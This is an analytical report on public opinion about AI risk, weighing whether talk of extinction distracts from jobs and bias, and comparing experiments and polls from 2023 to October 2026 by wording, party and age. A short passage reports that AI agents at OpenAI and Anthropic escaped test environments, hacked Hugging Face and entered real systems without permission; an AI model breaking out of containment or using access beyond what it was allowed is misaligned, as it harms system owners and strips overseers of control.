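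Even a real drop in this rating would not prove distraction, because someone who has just read about human extinction may give a racist hiring program a 7 instead of an 8 without caring any less about it. Readers of the extinction headlines rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely, though that result was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious conclusion than their title suggests. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious still, saying that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

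### What five headlines cannot show

The critics are concerned about years of coverage, while the participants read five headlines and then answered questions. By February 2024 anyone who followed the news, including people in the control group, had probably come across the extinction statement, so the experiment measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already seen such warnings. The participants also came from Prolific, an opt-in platform, though Hoes and Gilardi balanced them by gender and ideology.

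The ratings also let participants give every danger the highest score, whereas a voter has only one vote and a newspaper only one front page. Studies 1 and 2 included a ranking of outcomes, and Study 1 included a petition for responsible AI development. These measures are closer to a real choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their published test on the ratings.

The paper also reports immediate harms as a group. If extinction headlines made people worry less about jobs and more about misinformation, the two changes could cancel out. The experiment therefore supports a weaker conclusion about jobs than a caption in the university's news release, which claims that people fear more for their jobs than for their survival.

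No other team appears to have published a replication. The ratings date from the first half of 2024, and fear for humanity has grown since then, so a repeat today might produce different ratings for both kinds of risk.

People surveyed at a Harvard event in March 2026 had a much longer exposure, of about an hour. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, about 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after.

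The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) kept the same estimate, while 33% raised it and 7% lowered it. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, though that group is too small to show much.

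The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and 93% already agreed with the extinction statement when they arrived. The survey had no comparison group, some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and Soares is one of the two people who wrote up the results. The survey does suggest that an hour of argument can change minds, at least among newcomers. But it included no questions about jobs, bias or fraud, so it can't show whether the audience's new worry replaced an old one.

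### When messages have to compete

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had people choose between messages about different dangers. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, and it prevents people from rating every message as important.

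Jobs scored highest and existential risk lowest. Existential risk came fourth of the six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds, but last or second to last in most other groups. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the extinction statement and the other big warnings. If the public paid so little attention to extinction, talk of it can hardly have affected their worry about jobs much.

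They were looking for messages that would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative, so they did not measure distraction. They had also argued beforehand that extinction is a bad theme for campaigns, partly because people avoid reminders of their own death. But a researcher could adapt their method to test for distraction by showing a random half of the participants a week of extinction coverage and then letting everyone choose between messages. If both halves chose messages about jobs equally often, that would be evidence against the distraction hypothesis, at least for the public.

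### Newspapers, grants and lawmakers

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A proper test would have to measure these before and after a burst of extinction coverage, and estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose a committee has 100 hours for hearings and spends 40 on jobs, 30 on fraud, 10 on extinction and 20 on matters unrelated to AI. If extinction then gets 25 hours, the extra 15 might come from jobs, as the critics fear, from the unrelated matters, or from the committee sitting for longer.

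Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether talk of extinction distracts from jobs and bias, but a study of news coverage offers partial evidence. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) describes how a language model labeled the risks in a large collection of news articles. Extinction or the collapse of civilization accounted for 3.5% of the labels, too few to have taken much space from other topics. But a share at one point in time doesn't show whether coverage of jobs shrank when coverage of extinction grew, and it doesn't reflect that a front-page story matters more than a paragraph on page 20.

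Swoboda and colleagues looked at what politicians had done about AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. Their examples also don't show what the politicians would have done if nobody had talked about extinction.

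They rely partly on an online analysis from 2023, which compared laws, grants and Google searches before and after that spring's warnings. After allowing for general interest in AI, it found that more searches about existential risk went with more searches for Bender herself and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. It found the opposite link for "copyright", but that word covers far more than AI, and searches for it still rose after the warnings. It found no clear effect for most other topics. The Ford Foundation also gave the League a larger grant after the warnings, with $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. But three of the four roundtables on risks at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

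The findings from search data assume that no hidden cause affected both kinds of search, which is doubtful in a year when ChatGPT raised interest in everything about AI. The grants are better evidence against a sudden loss of funding, but foundations plan slowly, so a gradual loss would have shown up later.

Bernie Sanders's statements provide an example for each side. His main subject in 2025 was jobs. He left them out of his first announcement of the superintelligence bill, as the critics would predict, but had returned to them in his speeches by December 2026.

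### One worry or two

Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis found that existential and immediate risks formed separate factors, suggesting that people have distinct attitudes toward them. Travis M. instead found a single dominant factor behind 16 concerns, which points to one general attitude. Both findings can be right, because distinct attitudes can still be correlated.

Suppose a survey has two questions about extinction and two about immediate harms. The two extinction questions correlate at 0.7 with each other, as do the two about immediate harms, but any question from one pair correlates at only 0.4 with a question from the other. The strongest factor then accounts for

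(1 + 0.7 + 2 × 0.4) / 4 = 62.5%

of the variation in the answers, and a second factor, which separates extinction from immediate harms, accounts for

(1 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.4) / 4 = 22.5%

One researcher could report a dominant general worry and another could report two kinds of worry, from the same answers.

The questions differed too. Only one of Travis M.'s 16 items was about superintelligence, and only a few others, such as handing over control to AI, were close to it, so there were few items that could have formed a separate factor for fears about humanity. He also asked how concerned people were, while Hoes and Gilardi asked what AI could do, how likely it was and how much it would matter. A person who is anxious about most things may be concerned about both threats even if her beliefs about them are quite separate.

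In Travis M.'s survey, people who worried more about superintelligence also tended to worry more about jobs. This counts against the simplest form of the distraction hypothesis, in which worry is a fixed quantity and more worry about one threat means less about another. But the survey compares different people, and someone who worries more than others about everything may still think less about their job in a month when the news is full of talk of extinction. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both fears several times over such a month.

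## The warnings of September 2026 and the polls that followed

In September 2026 Americans saw far more warnings of an AI catastrophe than the five headlines that participants read in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment. A researcher quit Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives, a former colleague put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, and the heads of rival companies agreed that they ought to slow down. Pollsters began asking about the danger within a week of the resignation. Between a third and three-quarters of Americans said they feared for humanity, depending on the question. But in the poll where people rated both dangers on the same scale, about twice as many saw a high risk to jobs as to humanity.

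### From the summer's escapes to a White House accord

In July OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also announced that summer that its models had broken out of tests and entered real computer systems without permission. The announcements came about a week apart, and both companies paused some testing while they added safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

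On September 6, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". He wrote that results inside the company had made him more confident that AI could soon help improve itself, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports. He called for "extreme caution" and argued that an AI can be dangerous without beating people at everything, as long as it beats them at enough things.

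Two days later, on September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first". He also claimed that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but admit their fear in private.

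Coxon's one hopeful point was that the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace, but he added that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. The posts reprinted in The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) are entirely about survival and control, and none mentions jobs.

People had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research. He wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did not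 yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He considered the risk from existing models low.

A 10% risk over ten years averages about 1% a year. If Hubinger thinks today's models are fairly safe, he must expect most of the danger to come later in the decade, from systems that don't exist yet. His figure is at least twice the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, though that survey also counted a permanent loss of human power.

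Some engineers thought he should not have given a number at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right about the lack of a record, and a reader should treat the 10% as one well-informed person's opinion. But warnings without numbers can be too vague. "A serious risk" could mean one in a thousand or one in two, and the word "moderate" caused the same problem in the polls that followed.

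By September 12, Dario Amodei had published his essay urging American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman and Musk had endorsed it. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that OpenAI also canceled the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns, and put off its plans to go public in 2026.

President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and kept arguing that the United States has to stay ahead of China. In September he met several technology leaders at the White House, where major AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal and external reviews. Trump described the accord as a "constitution" with which the companies would police themselves. It is very different from Sanders's bill, under which people could go to prison,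 and from what Coxon had asked for, since reviewing a model doesn't slow anyone down unless a bad review stops its release.

### Seven polls in a month

Within a week of Coxon's resignation, the London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico, from September 13 to 15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These groups add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to "two-thirds". Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), and the remaining 15% or so presumably didn't know.

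Several other polls followed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports one by Reuters and Ipsos. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll it ran for the Economist. The Associated Press and the research center NORC asked mostly about the pace of AI and the government's priorities. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on September 30. Of these polls, only the one by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in October asked people to rate extinction and job losses on a single scale.

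| Poll of U.S. adults | When, and how many people | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15; 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18; 2,051 | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most are worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20; 1,277 | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
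| Economist/YouGov | September 18–21 | How serious AI's risks are | Roughly four in ten say very serious |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 9–13; 2,545 | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

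The Economist figure is an estimate based on YouGov's shares for Democrats, Independents and Republicans, assuming the three groups are similar in size.

### Why the figures run from 33% to 73%

Only three of the seven pollsters asked directly about the end of humanity. A newspaper could have reported that 73%, 63% or 33% of Americans fear it, though these figures are much closer than they look.

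Quinnipiac's 73% is a concern rating, a format that tends to give high figures. The wording also set a low bar, since respondents only had to worry that "future" systems "could potentially" threaten human survival. Politico's pollsters asked how great the risk was, which makes people think about likelihood. But they offered "moderate", an easy middle answer that may mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. ABC's 33% counts only people who called the risk high.

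The polls agree more closely if we compare only the strongest answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned. In Politico's, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, and in ABC's, 33% called it high. So a little over a third of American adults seem to take the danger very seriously, and another quarter to a third think there is some danger. The three questions differ, though, and some of this agreement may be luck.

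The four-point gap between Politico's 37% and ABC's 33% is slightly larger than chance usually produces with samples of this size. It may come from the wording, since ABC's pollsters asked about extinction, while a person could take "destroy humanity" to include a world in which people survive under machine rule. It may also come from the timing, since a month had passed and other news had taken over. The samples may have differed in quality as well, because ABC used a probability-based panel and Public First may have used an opt-in one.

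The 17% who chose "almost certain" deserve some suspicion anyway. Taken literally, about one American adult in six believes that humanity is practically doomed. Hubinger, whose warning did much to start the whole discussion, gave a figure above 10%, which is far from certain. Some of the 17% probably do believe it, and others may have used the answer to show how much they dislike AI. The belief also seems unusually common in the United States. Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, and irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives an average of 12% for this answer. If that is a simple average, the other five countries (Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France) average

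(6 × 12 − 17) / 5 = 11%

The countries were more alike when "significant" and "moderate" risk were included. In each, 55% to 65% of people saw at least a moderate risk.

Wording also explains some odd differences from earlier polls. In March 2026 YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned about technology "causing" the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% in September looks like a huge increase, but its question was about AI that might threaten the human race. A better match is YouGov's December 2025 poll of 1,287 adults in Britain, in which 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. That is two points more than Quinnipiac found in the United States nine months later. The polls cover different countries, and fewer people in Britain were very concerned (29%, compared with Quinnipiac's 38%). Still, the British result makes it hard to attribute the 73% to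 the events of September, because a gently worded question had drawn a similar response months before the warnings.

### How much changed in September

Quinnipiac is one of the few pollsters that asked the same question before and after the warnings: whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In September the figures were 53% and 34%, so the month's events evidently did not change this opinion. But the question is about daily life, and a person can become frightened of superintelligence while still finding AI useful for recipes and bad at customer service, as she did in March. The result is therefore weak evidence about fear for humanity.

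Reuters and Ipsos asked about AI's impact on society. The share who called it negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in the four days up to September 20, the highest since they began asking in March. If the August poll was as large as the September one, the margin of error for the change is

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277) ≈ 3.8 points

so a three-point rise could be noise. It could also be real. Either way it is small, considering that 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

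A third comparison also shows no surge after the warnings. In May 2026, four months before them, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI development was moving too fast. In late September, AP-NORC found 64%, the figure that appeared in headlines in October. The drop probably doesn't mean that Americans calmed down over the summer, because the two organizations use different panels, and 8% of AP-NORC's respondents thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with 2% of YouGov's.

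YouGov's own September surveys led it to a different conclusion, that American concerns were "rising quickly". YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a similar rise in Britain in the days after the warnings. These findings can fit with Quinnipiac's if people became more worried about AI's risks without changing their view of AI as a whole. Many already had a poor opinion of AI, which left less room for that opinion to worsen.

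LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* covers a September Opinium poll in which almost one in four British adults, and about a third of 18- to 34-year-olds, said the warnings had made them use AI less or give it up. The vast majority of the adults who said this had only cut down. This is weak evidence of a change in behavior, because people are poor judges of why they do things, and even someone who used a chatbot only twice in the spring can truthfully say she now uses it less. A few weeks later, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons used AI every week. Usage records would be better evidence than people's memories.

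In Politico's poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% called the warnings marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. These results are compatible, because people who distrust an AI leader may still believe his warning, and may trust him even less to run his company because of it.

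### Whether fear for humanity overtook fear for jobs

It did in some politicians' speeches, most clearly those of Sanders, but not among the public, at least according to October's ABC poll.

| Possible consequence of the growth of AI | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
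| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

These figures, from The Pulse of NH, come from a probability-based panel and use a single scale, so this is about the fairest comparison of the two fears since the warnings. At least 32% of adults must see a high risk to jobs but not a high risk of extinction, because 65% rated the first risk as high and 33% the second. The share could be much larger, because some who rated extinction as a high risk may not have rated job losses that way.

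Fear for jobs also ranked above fear for humanity in a survey YouGov conducted for Anthropic in late 2025, when 64% of Americans feared losing jobs to AI and 27% feared a rogue AI that destroys civilization. In the newer survey, fear for jobs is about the same and fear for humanity is six points higher. The September warnings could explain the increase, but so could differences in the questions. Even if the whole increase is real, the gap between the two fears is still more than 30 points.

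Fear for jobs had also been high for some time. Before the warnings, McClain and Park and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had both found that about seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce jobs. Gallup (2026) noted, in its work on trust in business, that concern about AI eliminating American jobs was rising. Fear for humanity could have overtaken fear for jobs only if tens of millions of people had changed their minds in a month or stopped worrying about work.

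The 33% is still a substantial share, close to the 34% of Americans who see a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, which is what AI companies mostly advertise. Risk ratings also understate how much extinction matters to the people who fear it, because someone who ticks "high risk" for the death of everybody is more frightened than someone who ticks it for layoffs. If pollsters had asked which danger the government should prevent first, extinction might have ranked higher.

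In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workforce. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between them. "Human control" is also a broad phrase that covers both the fear of extinction and the wish to talk to a person when a bank refuses a loan.

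Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who fears for his own job, also brought up *The Terminator* when the Associated Press interviewed him for this poll. The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying that the robots "came back and killed everybody". He thought people could relate to that, but he didn't know where AI would end up and saw nothing he could do about it. Self-driving trucks were still his main worry.

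Hacking ranked first in ABC's list, ahead of jobs, after a summer in which AI agents had carried out hacks. People may learn more from events than from forecasts. If so, the summer's escapes probably shaped opinion more than Hubinger's percentage did, and a large wave of layoffs would raise fear for jobs more than essays by chief executives would. One list isn't enough to establish this, since hacking would probably have ranked high even without the Hugging Face attack.

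The ABC poll also seems to be the latest to have asked about both fears. YouGov's British report from late October describes concern centered on privacy and trust, which suggests that everyday complaints were prominent again within two months of the resignation. Before the warnings, only 6% of voters in the poll Jain reported on put AI among their top two issues, and nobody seems to have repeated that question. Asking it again would show whether people now rank AI alongside prices and health care.

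### Machines, or the people who use them

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Human use of AI was the greater worry for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that neither would do harm, and 12% had no opinion.

Both options in this forced choice concern harm to humanity rather than jobs, and they differ in the cause of that harm. A person who fears that terrorists will design a plague with AI and a person who fears a rogue superintelligence may both fear the end of the world, but the first belongs to the 52%. The result shows that more Americans blame people than machines for the threat to humanity, not that most dismiss it.

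Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the result to mean that Americans are "much more worried" about people misusing AI. That goes a little too far, because a forced choice doesn't measure how strongly people feel.

The CBS poll avoids this problem because respondents could worry about both. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would misuse it. Misuse was therefore the more common worry in both question formats. Karanam found the same order among AI researchers, who named malicious use and misuse more often than any other worry. Coxon and Hubinger were warning about the less common fear, that AI will escape its makers' control.

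CBS also found that people who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs were gloomier about AI in general than people who don't. This fits Travis M.'s finding that concerns about AI rise and fall together. The poll can't show which comes first, though. People may come to distrust AI in general after it replaces the receptionists at their office, or they may readily believe that it destroys jobs because they already distrust it.

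### Slowing down, pausing or stopping

After the warnings, every poll that asked about the pace of AI found that more people wanted to slow it down than carry on, but the size of the lead depended on the answers each poll offered.

| Poll | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, U.S. | Pause, because AI is "good enough", or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
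| Reuters/Ipsos, U.S. | Slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, U.S. | Four options for the pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Opinium for LBC, Britain | Includes a pause and a full stop | 37% pause until there are stronger safeguards, 18% stop altogether |

Blaze Media reported the 22% figure for Politico's undecided group. Politico's poll had no answer for people who want slower progress but no pause, or for people who want a pause for safety but think AI isn't good enough yet, perhaps because it hasn't cured their illness. Quinnipiac's poll helps because it separates stopping from slowing down. If all of the 30% who want to stop would choose a pause in a poll like Politico's, only about 18 of the 47 points for slowing down would need to join them to reach 48%. The other 29 points would go to "continue" or "don't know". Most people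 who want AI to slow down may therefore not want it to halt, which is also the main finding of the CBS poll.

Milder measures get more support. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted the law to hold AI companies to independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Because the question mentioned the slowdown, the result is more convincing than the answer to a plain "do you want AI to be safe?" would be. The White House accord falls short of what most respondents wanted, because companies signed it voluntarily.

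Americans seem less concerned about the race with China than President Trump is. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. The question presented the two goals as alternatives. Trump would reply that a country that falls behind can't make anybody else's AI safe, but the pollsters didn't present that argument to respondents.

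In the six countries that Public First surveyed for Politico, between 45% and 51% favored a pause, and between 31% and 40% wanted to continue. The countries differed less than one might expect, given that nearly all the companies concerned are American and that Spain or Germany would lose far less from a pause than the United States.

Support for a slowdown, like support for a data center moratorium, doesn't show which fear lies behind it. Quinnipiac's "stop" option mentions safety, so a respondent who cares only about jobs has little reason to choose it. But respondents can tell Reuters that slowing down would be a good thing whatever their reason.

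## How worry differs by politics, age, education and country

In 2023 YouGov found American liberals and conservatives about equally concerned that AI would end humanity, at 42% and 45%. By September 2026 concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

The new 17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the sample included about 300 people from each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8 points. The 3-point difference in 2023 could easily be noise, so it doesn't show that conservatives used to be the more frightened group.

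### Why some polls found no party difference

Several other polls found little or no political divide. In Travis M.'s October 2025 study for Clearer Thinking, being conservative or progressive did not predict how concerned people were about AI overall, and he concluded that AI had not been politicized "yet". In September 2026 CBS News found that opinions about AI did not closely follow party or age. In its coverage of Politico's poll from the same week, Blaze Media stressed that the two sides were close, with 17% of each thinking AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

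The date explains Travis M.'s result. Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) breaks the answers down by party, counting independents with the party they lean toward.

| Year | Republicans more concerned than excited | Democrats more concerned than excited |
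|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

The two parties were equally worried about AI in 2025, the year of the Clearer Thinking study. The same study by Travis M. might have found more worry among conservatives in 2023 and among progressives in 2026.

The choice of which answers to count can explain why the polls of September 2026 differ on the gap between the parties, though their dates can't. In Politico's poll, people who had voted Democratic in 2024 and those who had voted Republican matched only on the most extreme answer, "almost certain". A "significant" risk was the answer of 26% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters. Adding the two strongest answers gives 43% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters. Interfax, a Russian news agency, reported a similar gap in the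 share who saw at least a moderate risk, with 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. Some people probably choose "almost certain" to show how much they dislike AI, so that answer may reveal little about politics.

| Question, U.S. | Date | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | August 2023 | 75% of Democrats | 78% of Republicans |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | April 2026 | 52% of Democrats | 48% of Republicans |
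| Agree that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, which Congress should address | June 2026 | 87% of Democrats | 82% of Republicans |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | September 2026 | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| AI almost certain to destroy humanity, or a significant risk | September 2026 | 43% of Democratic voters | 34% of Republican voters |
| AI's risks are very serious | September 2026 | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |
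| High risk of human extinction | October 2026 | 40% of Democrats | 24% of Republicans |

The August 2023 figures come from a YouGov poll of registered voters that the radio station WIOD reported. YouGov asked about very serious risks in a poll for the Economist. The October figures come from a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that The Pulse of NH reported.

The gaps are small on statements that almost anybody can agree with, such as that something "could someday" happen or that Congress should deal with a risk. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows this within a single sample of 1,007 likely voters. Democrats and Republicans were only 5 points apart on the statement about losing control. But 40% of the Democrats and 28% of the Republicans were "mostly concerned" about AI, and when the only alternative was no regulation, 73% of the Democrats and 56% of the Republicans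 wanted to ban more powerful systems for the time being. The statement about control also makes two claims at once, so a Republican who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to monitor it may well agree.

YouGov's long-running series also compares liberals with conservatives, while most polls compare Democrats with Republicans, and many Democrats are moderates. In Pew's survey, 63% of liberal Democrats were more concerned than excited, up from 45% in 2023, and concern among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points over the same period. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. If liberals are about half of all Democrats, the other half must average

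2 × 56 − 63 = 49%

which is the same as the Republicans' figure. A poll that reports only party therefore hides much of the movement.

One poll points the other way. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that around March 1, 2026, 52% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters. Conservatives may react more strongly to "take control of humans" because it sounds more like tyranny than a technical accident. The date may matter too, because the poll came before the summer's runaway agents and before President Trump called the warnings a hoax. A month later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens its usual question about the end of the human race, and the parties were 4 points apart, well within the margin of error. Most of the partisan split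 over the threat to humanity may therefore have opened between April and September 2026.

### Whether fear for jobs split the same way

Fear for the country's jobs has shifted between the parties by almost as much as fear for humanity. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By June 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats did. The Republican figure went from 12 points higher than the Democratic one to 7 points lower, a swing of 19 points. On the end of humanity, the conservative figure went from 3 points higher to 17 points lower, a swing of 20. In both cases, nearly all of the change came from the left.

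The resulting gaps differ, though, because Republicans started out much more worried about jobs than about extinction. More than two-thirds of them still expect fewer jobs, while only a quarter see a high risk of extinction. In the October poll, majorities in every party, age group and income group saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. The Los Angeles Times reports that most Democrats and most Republicans want the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control, though about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast.

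Democrats worry more about jobs, however. In YouGov's April survey, 81% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans were concerned about AI replacing human jobs, but 59% of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 42% of Republicans.

Among the five risks in the October poll, inequality divided the parties most. Two-thirds of Democrats (66%) and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase it, a gap almost twice as wide as the one over extinction. A year earlier, Travis M. had found that conservatism was weakly linked to less concern about inequality and discrimination, but was not linked to concern about the other 14 dangers. Republicans and Democrats may therefore agree that AI will take a great many jobs but disagree about whether it will increase inequality.

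### Why the parties changed places

The simplest explanation is that people trust a new technology less when the other party is in power. Republicans were more worried under President Biden, and Democrats are more worried under President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down. The explanation fits the timing of Democrats' concern well, because it did not change between 2023 and 2024 and rose only after Trump's return. It fits Republicans less well, because their concern was already falling in 2024.

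Voters may also take their views on AI from the politicians they like. In 2026 Senator Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Trump dismissed the danger. In the October poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. If voters take their opinions from Trump, his closest supporters should now be the least afraid of AI. They were among the most afraid in the Fox poll around March 1, when 61% were highly concerned that it would take control of humans, so asking the same question again would test whether they follow him.

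Who delivers the warning also matters. In the summer of 2026, a research firm told focus groups that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Liberals and conservatives both supported the six proposed safety policies, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Focus groups are small, so these reactions may not be typical of the country. If they are, the September warnings, which came mostly from people at AI companies, would have frightened liberals more than conservatives.

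Liberals and conservatives also use AI differently. According to YouGov (2026), very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones in March 2026 to have ever used it (71% vs. 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% vs. 28%). Liberals may be avoiding a technology they dislike, or may dislike it because it did little for them when they tried it.

### Young adults

Concern has risen about as much among young adults as among Democrats. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in June 2026. The share of all adults rose by 15 points over the same period. Most of the increase among people over 30 came before the end of 2023, but concern has kept rising among younger adults.

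Young adults' expectations about jobs changed faster still. The share of Americans under 30 who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. They are now as likely to think so as people aged 30 to 64, and a little more likely than those over 65.

In Pew's figures, young adults' concern about AI in daily life had only caught up with that of people in their thirties and forties and people over 65, so the figures don't show that the young were the most worried generation. Later polls found them more worried than older adults. In October, 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, and in the AP-NORC poll people under 30 were more worried than people over 60 about how fast AI was developing.

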